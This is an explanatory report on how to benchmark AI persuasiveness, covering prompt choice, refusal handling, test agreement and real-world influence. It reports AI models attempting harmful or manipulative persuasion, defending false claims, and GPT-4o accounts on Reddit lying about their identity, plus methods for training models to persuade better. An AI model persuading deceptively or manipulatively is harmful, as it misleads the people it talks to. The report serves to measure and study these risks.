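- appealing to the participant's moral values
- listening at length before arguing
- pointing out that other people agree
- borrowing techniques from parliamentary debates

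The last prompt described all of these approaches and let the model choose.

The information prompt, which recommended facts and evidence, worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, about 2.3 points (27%) more than the plain prompt's 8.3. The next best prompt beat the plain one by 1.4 points. Prompts that recommended moral appeals or listening first did worse than the plain prompt, so advice on how to persuade can lower a model's score.

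Chen and colleagues reused the wording of the information prompt on newer models and compared it with a plain prompt of their own. The table gives the November results in percentage points, averaged over both issues and both sides, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) | +2.9 |
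| Gemini 3 | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) | +3.3 |

GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, whether the outcome was the share of people on the chatbot's side or the full five-point agreement scale. Gemini 3's result is less robust, because on the full scale it did slightly better with the information prompt.

The standard errors in the table include variation between issues and sides. Both prompts were tested on the same issues and sides, so these standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the prompt's effect. GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt in all four combinations of issue and side, by 2.6, 6.8, 8.2 and 22.0 points. The average loss is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

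The evidence that the information prompt helped Claude is much weaker. With that prompt, Claude did 6.1 and 8.9 points better on the minimum wage but 1.3 and 1.6 points worse on the tuition policy. The average gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

The August experiment showed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points with the plain prompt to 12.7 with the information prompt, which moved it from second place to last. The other three models did slightly better with the information prompt. Both models whose effects fell sharply came from OpenAI, so the company's post-training may be the cause, but two models are too few to establish this.

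### Why the same advice helped some models and hurt others

To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, rate the November conversations from 1 to 5 for ten tactics. With the information prompt, GPT-5's average rating for citing sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8. Its average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8 for asking about the participant's situation, and from 1.8 to 1.2 for urging people to act, for example by contacting a politician. Participants' opinions tended to shift further in conversations with more urging, but citing sources had no clear relationship with the size of the shift. The information prompt may therefore have led GPT-5 to replace tactics that worked with ones that didn't.

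However, the researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. For example, models may urge action once a person has been persuaded. In one published conversation, the chatbot urges the participant to contact their representatives just after remarking that the two of them agree.

The two prompts also differed in ways besides their advice about evidence. The plain prompt asked for concise replies without formatting, and the information prompt did not. Only the information prompt gave the model the role of a canvasser, discouraged emotional appeals and forbade it to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Any of these differences could have helped one model and hurt another. To find out which mattered, testers would have to change one instruction at a time.

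It is hard to say why the UK and US results disagree, because the plain prompts, participants and issues all differed. But the benefit of the information prompt already varied between models in the UK studies, where it helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped the August 2024 version.

Changing the prompt doesn't always change the models' ranking much. In the automatic test False Claim, Dementaviciute and colleagues gave every model the same eleven persuasion strategies, and the ranking under each strategy correlated at 0.64 to 0.95 with the overall ranking. The overall ranking largely reflected how often each model declined to argue for a false answer, and that rate may depend less on the strategy than persuasiveness does.

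Testers also need to record the system prompt. Pauli and colleagues gave Meta's LLaMA3 different personas in its system prompt and asked it only to paraphrase texts. The persona still substantially changed how persuasive the paraphrases sounded.

### A pooled ranking depends on the mix of prompts

Chen and colleagues used each prompt in about half of the conversations. In their main ranking, which pools the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. If *s* is the share of conversations that use the information prompt, a model's pooled score is roughly

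pooled score = *s* × score with information prompt + (1 − *s*) × score with plain prompt

With the figures in the table, GPT-5 would rank first if *s* were below 24%, second between 24% and 63%, third between 63% and 79%, and last above 79%. Its second place therefore depends on the researchers' decision to split the conversations evenly. An even split is a sensible way to compare two prompts, but there is no reason to think it matches how people use these models. Testers should publish a separate score for each prompt, so readers can weight the scores to suit their purpose.

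### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

If the best prompt differs between models, testers can justify either giving every model the same prompt or trying several prompts on each model and reporting the best result.

A test with a single prompt costs less to run, and other testers can repeat it exactly. It shows how each model performs with those particular instructions, but the wording may suit some models better than others. The information prompt did best in studies that included several OpenAI models, yet it lowered the scores of two later OpenAI models. A developer that used only this prompt could have mistaken GPT-5 for a weak persuader.

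Searching for the best prompt is more appropriate when the concern is misuse, because a propagandist can also try several prompts and keep the one that works. In the November data, with the better of the two prompts for each model, GPT-5 scores 20.4 points, Claude 20.3, Gemini 15.9 and Grok 13.7. GPT-5 and Claude are effectively tied, although each leads under one of the prompts.

A search for the best prompt is fair only if every model gets the same effort. The testers should try the same number of prompts on each model, use the same number of participants in each search, and decide beforehand when to stop. Otherwise the score partly measures how hard they tried. This is a particular risk when a developer's staff spend weeks refining the prompt for a new model but test its predecessor with last year's prompt. The staff may also know their own company's models better than a rival's, and making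 the same number of attempts on each doesn't correct for that.

### How choosing the best prompt inflates the score

The best of several prompts, like the top model in a ranking, probably owes part of its score to chance.

Suppose that several prompts are equally effective and their estimated effects are independent, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The table shows how much the highest estimate would exceed the true effect on average.

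| Prompts tried | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 8 | 2.1 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |

With eight prompts, the inflation is nearly as large as the real gain from the information prompt in the UK studies. A developer who tried twenty prompts on a new model and two on the old one would see an average improvement of about 2 points even if the models were equally persuasive. Trying the same number of prompts on each model inflates both scores by about the same amount, so the gap between them is less biased, but both scores are still too high.

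Researchers can choose the prompt with one group of participants and measure its effect with another. This avoids inflating the final score, because chance errors in the first group's results don't affect the second group's. The drawback is that the first group's results don't count toward that score.

Hackenburg and colleagues used a more efficient version, called cross-fitting, to estimate the effect of a model designed to be as persuasive as possible. They divided their data into parts and, for each part, used the other parts to predict which combinations of model, prompt and training would persuade best. They then measured how far opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. No conversation could be selected because of its own lucky result, so their estimate of 15.9 points is more trustworthy than the highest figure from a long list.

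The prompt that works best on one issue may not work best on another, so using new participants doesn't solve every problem. If testers had chosen Claude's prompt using the minimum wage results, they would have picked the information prompt. But on the tuition policy, averaged over the two sides, that prompt moved opinion by 19.0 points and the plain prompt moved it by 20.4. Testers who want a prompt for political persuasion in general should choose it on one set of issues and score it on another.

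Simulated persuadees would make the search much cheaper, but Chen, Chen and Li found that they respond worse than people to new material. Testers who rely on them could therefore reject the information prompt for a model whose facts would have persuaded real people. Testers can use simulations to discard prompts that clearly fail, then compare the remaining few on people.

### Extra training for persuasion

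Even with the best prompt, a score doesn't show how persuasive a model could be with further training. Hackenburg and colleagues tested further training in two of their UK studies. In the more successful approach, they trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and the persuader sent that reply. This raised the effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

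The persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller of the two, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is the most important result for anyone judging an open model, because it means that a low score at release is weak evidence that the model will stay unpersuasive.

The same approach added only 0.6 points on average to models that companies had already post-trained. It added nothing in one study and 0.8 points in the other. The researchers suggest these models' possible replies may be too similar for the choice between them to matter much. They also think their method understates what is possible, because it chose only among replies to the same prompt.

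A benchmark doesn't have to include extra training, which is expensive and would produce a more persuasive model than the one under test. But testers should describe the result as the released model's score with the stated prompt, not as a limit on what the model can do.

### Reasoning mode and token limits

Switching reasoning off for every model keeps replies fast and cheap and makes the test conditions more alike, but it may disable a feature that customers normally use. Leaving each model at its default setting tests the product as sold, but two models may then score differently because only one of them used reasoning. If a model can run with or without reasoning, testers can try both settings and list the results separately.

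Dementaviciute and colleagues report that their limits on output tokens cut some outputs short, particularly for models that reason before answering. The reasoning presumably used up part of the allowance, so the same limit can leave one model less room for its argument than another.

In Mislead Debate, the 512-token limit that changed the ranking also made it less stable. Removing the limit raised the test's reliability from 0.74 to 0.93. The safest course is to set a limit high enough that no model reaches it, control message length separately, and check the transcripts for replies that stop mid-sentence.

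### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so it tends to give similar replies when testers repeat a conversation. Higher temperatures produce more varied replies.

It isn't always possible to run every model at the same temperature, because some accept only their default. This was true of three of the fifteen models that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested: Claude-Fable-5.1, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K2.6. For the others, the researchers used the temperature from the study that each method came from, or the model's default if that study hadn't set one.

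To see how much temperature mattered, they repeated Subjective Opinion at temperature 0 with the ten models they ran themselves. The new ranking correlated at 0.79 with the original. Repeating the test with no changes gave a correlation of 0.68 for the same models, so changing the temperature had no visible effect beyond chance. The comparison covered only one method and none of the most advanced models. Still, it suggests that testers should work on the prompt before the temperature. The default temperature is a reasonable choice if testers record it.

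### Message length and reply speed

A fixed message length helps testers compare the quality of arguments, but models don't always write to the length requested. Pauli and colleagues told their models to keep rewritten texts about as long as the originals, because length might make a text seem more persuasive. The models still tended to write more when asked to be more persuasive and less when asked to be less persuasive, and LLaMA3's texts differed most from the original length. Testers who need equal lengths have to measure the replies and have the model rewrite any that are too long.

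A tight word limit also makes it harder for models to persuade by making many factual claims. In the UK studies, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that normally makes many claims would therefore lose more persuasiveness under a word limit than one that makes few.

Reply speed matters most when the conversation has a time limit. Chen and colleagues allowed 500 seconds, so a model that took 20 seconds over each of seven replies would keep the participant waiting for 140 of them. Limiting the number of turns instead avoids this, although people may still get bored with a slow model and leave. Testers can also delay the faster models so that every reply takes equally long. This isolates the effect of the words but hides an advantage that a fast model would have with real users. Limits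 on length and speed are also useful in comparisons with human persuaders, who can't type as fast as a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues placed such limits on the AI in their 2026 study of experts.

### Web search

Without web search, a model can use only what it learned in training and what the participant tells it. Leaving search off makes the test easier to repeat, because web pages change between rounds. With search, the model can cite recent events and check its facts, as many products do. Web search may matter more with the information prompt, which asks the model for specific studies and facts that the participant is unlikely to know.

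Each company's search tool may find different pages, so switching search on for every model doesn't make the conditions equal. Testers can instead give all the models the same search tool or the same stored collection of documents. A stored collection also lets them repeat the test later, but it becomes outdated and doesn't show how well a product's own search works.

### Information about the participant

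Testers can also tell the model about the person it is talking to. In the simplest version, Hackenburg and colleagues added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the prompt. In other versions, they also used details such as age, education and party loyalty when training the model or choosing its replies. Personalisation raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.4 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no version added more than 1 point.

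For most benchmarks, it therefore makes sense to withhold participants' personal information from every model. The score hardly changes, participants reveal less about themselves, and later testers don't have to collect the same details. If a product keeps a memory of earlier conversations with its users, testing it with that memory would be more realistic. A short questionnaire may also contain less information about someone than months of chat history, so the small effect in these studies may not apply to such products.

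The 0.4-point figure measures only the benefit of information supplied in advance. A model without that information can still ask questions or adapt to what the participant says. In the November conversations, asking about the participant's situation was one of GPT-5's most prominent tactics with the plain prompt. Advance information might help a model more when it writes a single fixed text, because it cannot ask.

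## Separating inability to persuade from refusal

The prompt and settings can also affect whether a model attempts the task, so a low score may reflect unwillingness instead of weak arguments. Among the models that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared, Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion methods, but in the bottom two on all three manipulation methods in their main analysis. One of those three was MakeMeSay, the secret codeword game, which it refused to play. Given how well it argued elsewhere, its last place among the fifteen models in that game probably reflects the refusal rather than an inability to steer a conversation.

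Refusals distort persuasion scores more as models improve. The models that did better on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following more often refused to defend false claims (a rank correlation of 0.76). Changes to safeguards between releases can therefore lower the score of a model that has become more persuasive, or raise the score of one that argues no better than before.

### Open and indirect refusal

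Testers can automatically find most open refusals, in which the model says that it won't do the task. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked for the signal that some providers send when a model declines, searched the start of each message for common refusal phrases, and ended the conversation at the first match. Liu and colleagues had people check for refusals and used a stricter definition. The model had to name the ethical problem, clearly decline, and keep declining for the whole conversation. A model that declined at first and then gave in would count as refusing in the first study and as complying in the second.

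In an indirect refusal, the model replies but does something other than the task. In False Claim, where the persuader writes misleading evidence for a wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused openly, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) report in *It's the Thought that Counts* that the open model Qwen3-32B, when told to talk a user into a crime, sometimes argued for studying criminals' methods to stop them. A persuader can also replace the assigned request with an easier one. Liu and colleagues told their judge to mark this down, since a persuader could otherwise score well by getting agreement to something trivial.

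A list of phrases won't catch indirect refusals, so testers need a judge to check whether each output argues for the assigned position. Dementaviciute and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, but only for False Claim, because indirect refusals look different in each task. Their refusal rates for the other eight methods therefore count only open refusals.

### How refusals change a ranking

Counting both kinds, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, from the Korean company LG, declined least often, in 12% of False Claim paragraphs, and Claude-Fable-5.1 declined most often, in 84%. Models that declined more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.81).

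The ranking changed a great deal when the researchers scored only the paragraphs that argued for the false answer. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 91% of these, against a median of 63%. Only about 36% of its paragraphs argued as asked, so if the paragraphs that corrected the false answer misled nobody, it succeeded in about a third of all its paragraphs. Scoring this way also raised False Claim's average correlation with the other methods from −0.26 to 0.38.

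Open refusals had a smaller effect across all the methods. The average correlation between pairs of methods was 0.25 when refusals counted as zero and 0.34 when the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies. Almost all of this increase comes from two models, so a different choice of fifteen models could have given a much larger or smaller effect. Claude-Fable-5.1's refusals in MakeMeSay account for more than half of the increase. Most of the rest comes from MakeMePay, the con artist game, where Claude-Fable-5.1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every time. Even 0.34 is weak agreement, so open refusals explain only part of the disagreement between methods.

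### Counting refusals as zero or leaving them out

Published studies often don't report how they treated refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted methods from seven academic studies, five of which don't mention refusals. In the other two, Bozdag and colleagues counted refusals as failed outputs, and Liu and colleagues reported them as a separate outcome.

Counting a refusal as zero describes the model as its users encounter it. Leaving refusals out describes how well the model persuades when it does the task. The two rules can even disagree about whether a new version is more persuasive than the old one. In this invented example, a developer runs the same 100 tasks on both versions:

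| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 50 |
| Attempted | 90 | 50 |
| Succeeded | 45 | 35 |
| **Score with refusals as zero** | **45%** | **35%** |
| **Score with refusals left out** | **50%** | **70%** |

Under the first rule, persuasiveness fell by 10 points. Under the second, it rose by 20. Both calculations are correct.

Testers should therefore publish both the refusal rate and the success rate among attempts, since readers can't recover either from the combined score. Dementaviciute and colleagues also recommend reporting refusals separately, including indirect ones.

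A score of zero also means different things in different tests. In Reduce Meat, the simulated person's intentions can move by up to six points in either direction, so a model that refuses scores better than one whose arguments backfire. In Rationale, a model as persuasive as GPT-4 would score 0.5, and a refusal counted as zero is the worst possible result. The same refusal rate can therefore lower a model's score more in one test than in another.

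### The tasks a model accepts may be easier

Leaving refusals out means that each model's score covers only the tasks it accepted. Suppose that half of the 100 tasks in the example ask for something ordinary, such as support for a policy, and half for something harmful. The results could break down like this:

| | Old version attempted | Old version succeeded | New version attempted | New version succeeded |
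|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary tasks | 50 | 35 | 50 | 35 |
| 50 harmful tasks | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are the same as before, but the new version is no better at persuading. Both versions succeeded in 35 of the 50 ordinary tasks. The score rose from 50% to 70% only because the new version refused the hardest tasks, which removed them from the score.

Something similar may have happened in real tests. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of their unethical tasks but had the highest average effectiveness of the four models they compared, at 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5. If refusals had received the lowest rating, a model that refused more than half of the tasks couldn't have averaged above 3, so its average presumably covers only tasks it accepted. If those were the milder requests, the persuadee may have agreed to them more readily. GPT-5.6-Sol's 91% may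 be inflated in the same way, if the model defended false answers mainly to obscure questions, on which the persuadee was also easier to mislead.

Testers can reduce this problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them attempted. In the example, that gives both versions 70%. But this may leave few tasks. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refusals, the number of Mislead Debate questions with a score for all fifteen models fell from 185 to 77, and the method's reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.39. In MakeMePay, no game was left. A comparison of two versions would usually keep more tasks.

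Another option is to calculate the range of success rates that would be possible without refusals. The new version's true success rate would be 35% if it would have failed every task it refused, and 85% if it would have succeeded at all of them. The same calculation gives 45% to 55% for the old version. The ranges overlap, so without further assumptions the test can't show which version is more persuasive.

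Testers can also choose tasks that models rarely refuse. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran Benign Request only on ethically neutral scenarios for this reason. This measures ability more cleanly, but a model's skill at winning harmless requests may not carry over to harmful ones.

In experiments with people, leaving out refusals can also bias the comparison with the control group. For example, a model might refuse more often when a participant mentions a personal crisis, and dropping those conversations would leave participants who no longer match the control group. The main result should therefore include everyone assigned to the model. If refused conversations have no effect on opinion, testers can then divide the treatment effect by the share of conversations in which the model complied. An effect of 6 points with 75% compliance implies an average effect of 8 points in the conversations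 where the model complied.

### Scoring the attempt instead of the success

Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval directly measures a model's willingness to persuade. It covers 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. GPT-4o plays a user who initially disbelieves the claim, and the tested model is told to change the user's mind. One model checks each of the tested model's messages for an open refusal, and another decides whether it is an attempt to persuade. Each message is labeled an attempt, a refusal or neither, and many indirect refusals are labeled neither.

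The researchers checked the labels on a sample that left out open refusals, which are easy to recognise. The evaluator agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on plainly harmful topics. It was much worse at rating how hard a model tried to persuade, so the test uses a yes-or-no label. When five different evaluators labelled the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, its measured attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. A difference of a few points between test rounds could therefore come from changing the evaluator.

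In a 2025 study, every model tested attempted persuasion on the harmless topics, but on plainly harmful ones they ranged from almost complete refusal to almost complete compliance. A model's general safeguards did not reliably predict whether it would attempt harmful persuasion. GPT-4o, for example, attempted persuasion on 59 of the 100 harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts.

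The attempt rate can change sharply between releases. Kowal and colleagues tested the March, May and June 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two of the five kinds of harmful topic, the June version attempted to persuade about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. The researchers had reported their findings to Google in the meantime. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, their February 2026 update, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every harmful request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with less than 10%.

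The Gemini 3 result depends on the reasoning setting. The attempt rate on harmful topics was about 90% with low reasoning and 25% with high reasoning, whereas the setting made no visible difference for the other two models. A developer that changed the default reasoning setting between releases could therefore change the attempt rate without retraining the model. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was also 75% after two sentences were removed from the prompt, including one that described the exchange as research.

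A higher attempt rate doesn't show that a model has become more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* counted how often a model used eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in conversations with people about public policy. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of its messages when the researchers told it to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it the same kind of goal without that instruction. The effects on participants' beliefs and behaviour didn't differ significantly between the two conditions, though there could be a difference too small for the study to detect.

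Most tests of whether a model will attempt persuasion still instruct it to persuade. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removes that instruction to measure how readily models try to persuade unprompted. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made no attempts on the plainly harmful topics. This result is reassuring about that model, but it is weak evidence about larger models with different training.

### Testing before the final safety training

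Developers can also run the same tasks on a model before and after its final safety training. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that OpenAI has tested models with and without their safeguards. If a model scores 60% before this training and 10% after it, refusals probably explain most of the difference, which the developer can confirm by reading the transcripts.

The earlier score can still understate ability. A model that hasn't finished training may be worse at following instructions or keeping a conversation on topic, and it may already refuse some tasks.

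Developers should also state which version of the model each published score describes. If a company published last year's score from before safety training and this year's from after it, persuasiveness could appear to fall even if both models were equally able to persuade and had the same safeguards at release.

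## Checking whether the tests agree with each other and with persuasion outside them

If several tests measure the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Testers can check this without knowing the correct order, which helps because nobody has a definitive measure of persuasiveness. Agreement wouldn't prove that the tests measure persuasion, since they could all be measuring something else, such as fluency. But if each test gives a stable ranking and the rankings still differ, the tests can't all be measuring the same thing.

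### How far nine automatic tests agree

Dementaviciute and colleagues published this check in October 2026, using their nine methods and fifteen models. Eight methods were reliable enough to include, and the rank correlation between pairs of them averaged 0.25, with a maximum of 0.73. Across all nine methods, seven different models ranked first. Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked first on two methods and last on another.

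Unstable rankings would produce low agreement by chance. Researchers correct for this with the formula

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.25, correcting for their unreliability raises the correlation to 0.28. For the eight methods, the correction raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, even though it used the low end of each reliability estimate, which makes the correction larger. A common standard for two tests of one ability is a correlation of 0.7, so chance in the choice of claims, codewords or scenarios is very unlikely to explain the disagreement.

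The choice of models adds more uncertainty. The confidence interval that allows for it runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so a different set of fifteen models might show no agreement or twice as much as these did.

The agreement between methods comes mostly from the weaker models. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, which include all the smallest ones, and 0.00 among the five frontier (most advanced) models. Most methods put the smallest models near the bottom and then disagree about the rest. Some disagreement is expected, because models of similar ability are harder to rank, and with only five models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes a correlation by 0.1. But regulators and developers care most about the frontier models, and the choice of test could largely decide which of those looks most persuasive.

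### Task type and general capability

The researchers also checked whether the tests measured anything besides general capability. They gave every model 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and 541 prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction following. They then combined the results into one capability score. The table shows each method's rank correlation with that score and with the average ranking from the other methods.

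| Method | Type of task | With general capability | With the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | rational persuasion | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | rational persuasion | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Reduce Meat | rational persuasion | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite Text | rational persuasion | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Benign Request | rational persuasion | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMeSay | manipulation | 0.58 | 0.52 |
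| MakeMePay | manipulation | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False Claim | manipulation | −0.57 | −0.37 |

The five tests of rational persuasion agreed moderately with one another, with an average agreement of 0.56. The three tests of manipulation showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the rest (0.06). How a test scores persuasion seemed to matter less. For example, tests with the same kind of scorer agreed no better than tests with different kinds.

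The split between the two types of task is less clear than these averages suggest. MakeMeSay counts as manipulation, but its scores correlate with capability and with the other methods about as strongly as Rewrite Text's do. Benign Request is classed as rational persuasion, although its prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies the persuader can use. The researchers found that reclassifying it could halve the difference between the groups. After they corrected for the number of groupings they had tried, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

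Shared dependence on capability can make two tests agree even if they have nothing else in common. Testers can remove it with a partial correlation:

adjusted correlation = (*r*<sub>AB</sub> − *r*<sub>AC</sub> × *r*<sub>BC</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>AC</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>BC</sub>²))

Here *r*<sub>AB</sub> is the correlation between the two tests, and *r*<sub>AC</sub> and *r*<sub>BC</sub> are their correlations with capability. Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat correlate at 0.56. Their correlations with capability, 0.90 and 0.63, multiply to 0.57, so capability accounts for all of their agreement and the adjusted correlation is −0.01. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, the adjustment raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.39, because more capable models refused False Claim more often and this hid the positive correlation between the tests. Across all pairs, the adjustment lowers the average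 correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

Subjective Opinion scores have a correlation of 0.90 with capability, so a tester could have predicted most of the ranking from two general tests unrelated to persuasion. That doesn't make it a bad test, since a more capable model may well argue better. But if a new release scores higher, the developer can't tell whether it has become better at persuading in particular or just better at following instructions and staying on topic. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore recommend running a capability test on the same models and publishing the correlation.

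The low agreement among manipulation tests fits an earlier result. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (June 2026), Zaman and others tested six models in six settings built within a single framework. The models that manipulated most often in one setting were not reliably the ones that did so in another, and the average rank correlation between settings was only 0.055. The shared framework makes differences in software and format a less likely explanation for the low correlation. However, the study measured how often models manipulated, not how well the manipulation worked, and six models are few for comparing rankings.

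The October comparison covered only eight methods, too few to explain the disagreement with any confidence. The researchers ran adapted versions, so the original tests might agree more or less than these did. Every test that needed a simulated persuadee used the same one. This should have made the rankings more alike, so it probably didn't cause the disagreement, but if the persuadee gave in too easily, it could have hidden real differences between strong models.

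### A more stable order with human participants

Chen and colleagues found a much steadier order when people were the persuadees. These are the August effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Tuition policy | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

Only the bottom two models change places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. In November, Grok 4 scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on every issue, whichever side the chatbot argued.

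This is consistent with the comparison of automatic tests, because Chen and colleagues changed the topic but kept the task the same. The correlation of 0.25 comes from comparing tasks as different as arguing for a policy and getting someone to hand over money. Among the automatic tests, the closest equivalent to Chen and colleagues' comparison is splitting Subjective Opinion's 100 claims into two halves and ranking the models on each, which gave a reliability of 0.98.

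The human result suggests that skill at arguing about policy carries over from one issue to another, at least among these models. It doesn't show that Claude would also be the best at scamming people. The evidence is also weaker than 19,145 participants might suggest, because two random orders of four models would match at least as well as the August ones about one time in six. The order was stable across issues but not across prompts, since changing the prompt moved GPT-5 from first place to last.

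Neither study shows which automatic test best predicts how people react. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, researchers have checked only some automatic methods against human judgements. Agreement was strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. To find out whether model rankings also differ between tasks when the models try to persuade people, testers would have to run the same models on several tasks with human participants, such as changing their opinion on a policy and getting them to donate.

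### Why scores may overstate influence in ordinary life

An experiment pays people to read what the model writes. Outside it, a persuader first has to get their attention, which Simon considers the harder part. The number of people a campaign persuades is roughly

people persuaded = people contacted × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Most benchmarks measure only the last term. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) gives figures for the second. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used a chatbot to text voters before the November 2026 midterm elections. His campaign sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people (1.7%) had a conversation with it. Vector Political, a firm that runs such chatbots for campaigns, reported over 35,000 conversations from over 3 million texts, or about 1.2%. If the chatbot persuaded 10% of the people it talked to,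 a smaller effect than Chen and colleagues measured, Parsi's texts would have gained him about 40 supporters.

The people who do engage may be unusually attentive. A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than the nine-minute average in the UK studies. But that hour may include long gaps between texts, and Vector sells the service.

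The cost of reaching people also shrinks AI's advantage. Simon cites an estimate, by a team that includes Chen, that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving of 25% to 52% matters to a campaign but is much smaller than the gap in production costs between a chatbot and a team of canvassers.

Opinions about candidates also seem harder to move than opinions about policies. CBS News describes an experiment from *Nature* in which chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election. When the conversations focused on policy, Trump supporters moved nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved 2.3 points towards Trump. In the UK policy studies, people who initially disagreed moved by 15.2 points. The models, countries and questions differed,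 so the results aren't strictly comparable, but a score from policy questions is probably a poor guide to how many votes a chatbot could change.

A model can also write more than a human in the same time, but the extra text helps only if the other person reads it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, describes a test in which elite debaters matched AI systems after the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to the debaters' message length. Either change could have closed the gap. If the length limit did, the AI's lead should also shrink with busy readers who skim a message or close it.

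Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion were as powerful as the studies suggest, its effects should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

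This is decent evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and polls can miss by several points for other reasons. Most of the money also went on advertisements, whereas the experiments with the largest effects tested conversations. Few people seem to have discussed the election with a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 US adults, 8% said they used chatbots for information about the election. Of those, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. If chatbots had changed the votes of one in ten of that 3%, all in the same direction, they would have changed the votes of 0.3% of adults, far too few to detect in a polling error.

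Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This supports the view that getting attention is the main obstacle. However, the report covers only operations that OpenAI detected, and the most effective ones may have been better at avoiding detection.

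### Why scores may understate influence

Experiments also leave out some of what a real persuader, such as a propagandist, could do. Researchers can't ethically let a model pose as a victim of a crime or push people towards violence, and they have to tell participants afterwards what happened.

The best-known attempt to test persuasion without these limits is an experiment on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView that became public in 2025. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post replies through anonymous accounts without telling the forum's users. According to Linch, who links to a report by the news site The Decoder, the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in how often they changed minds. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash.

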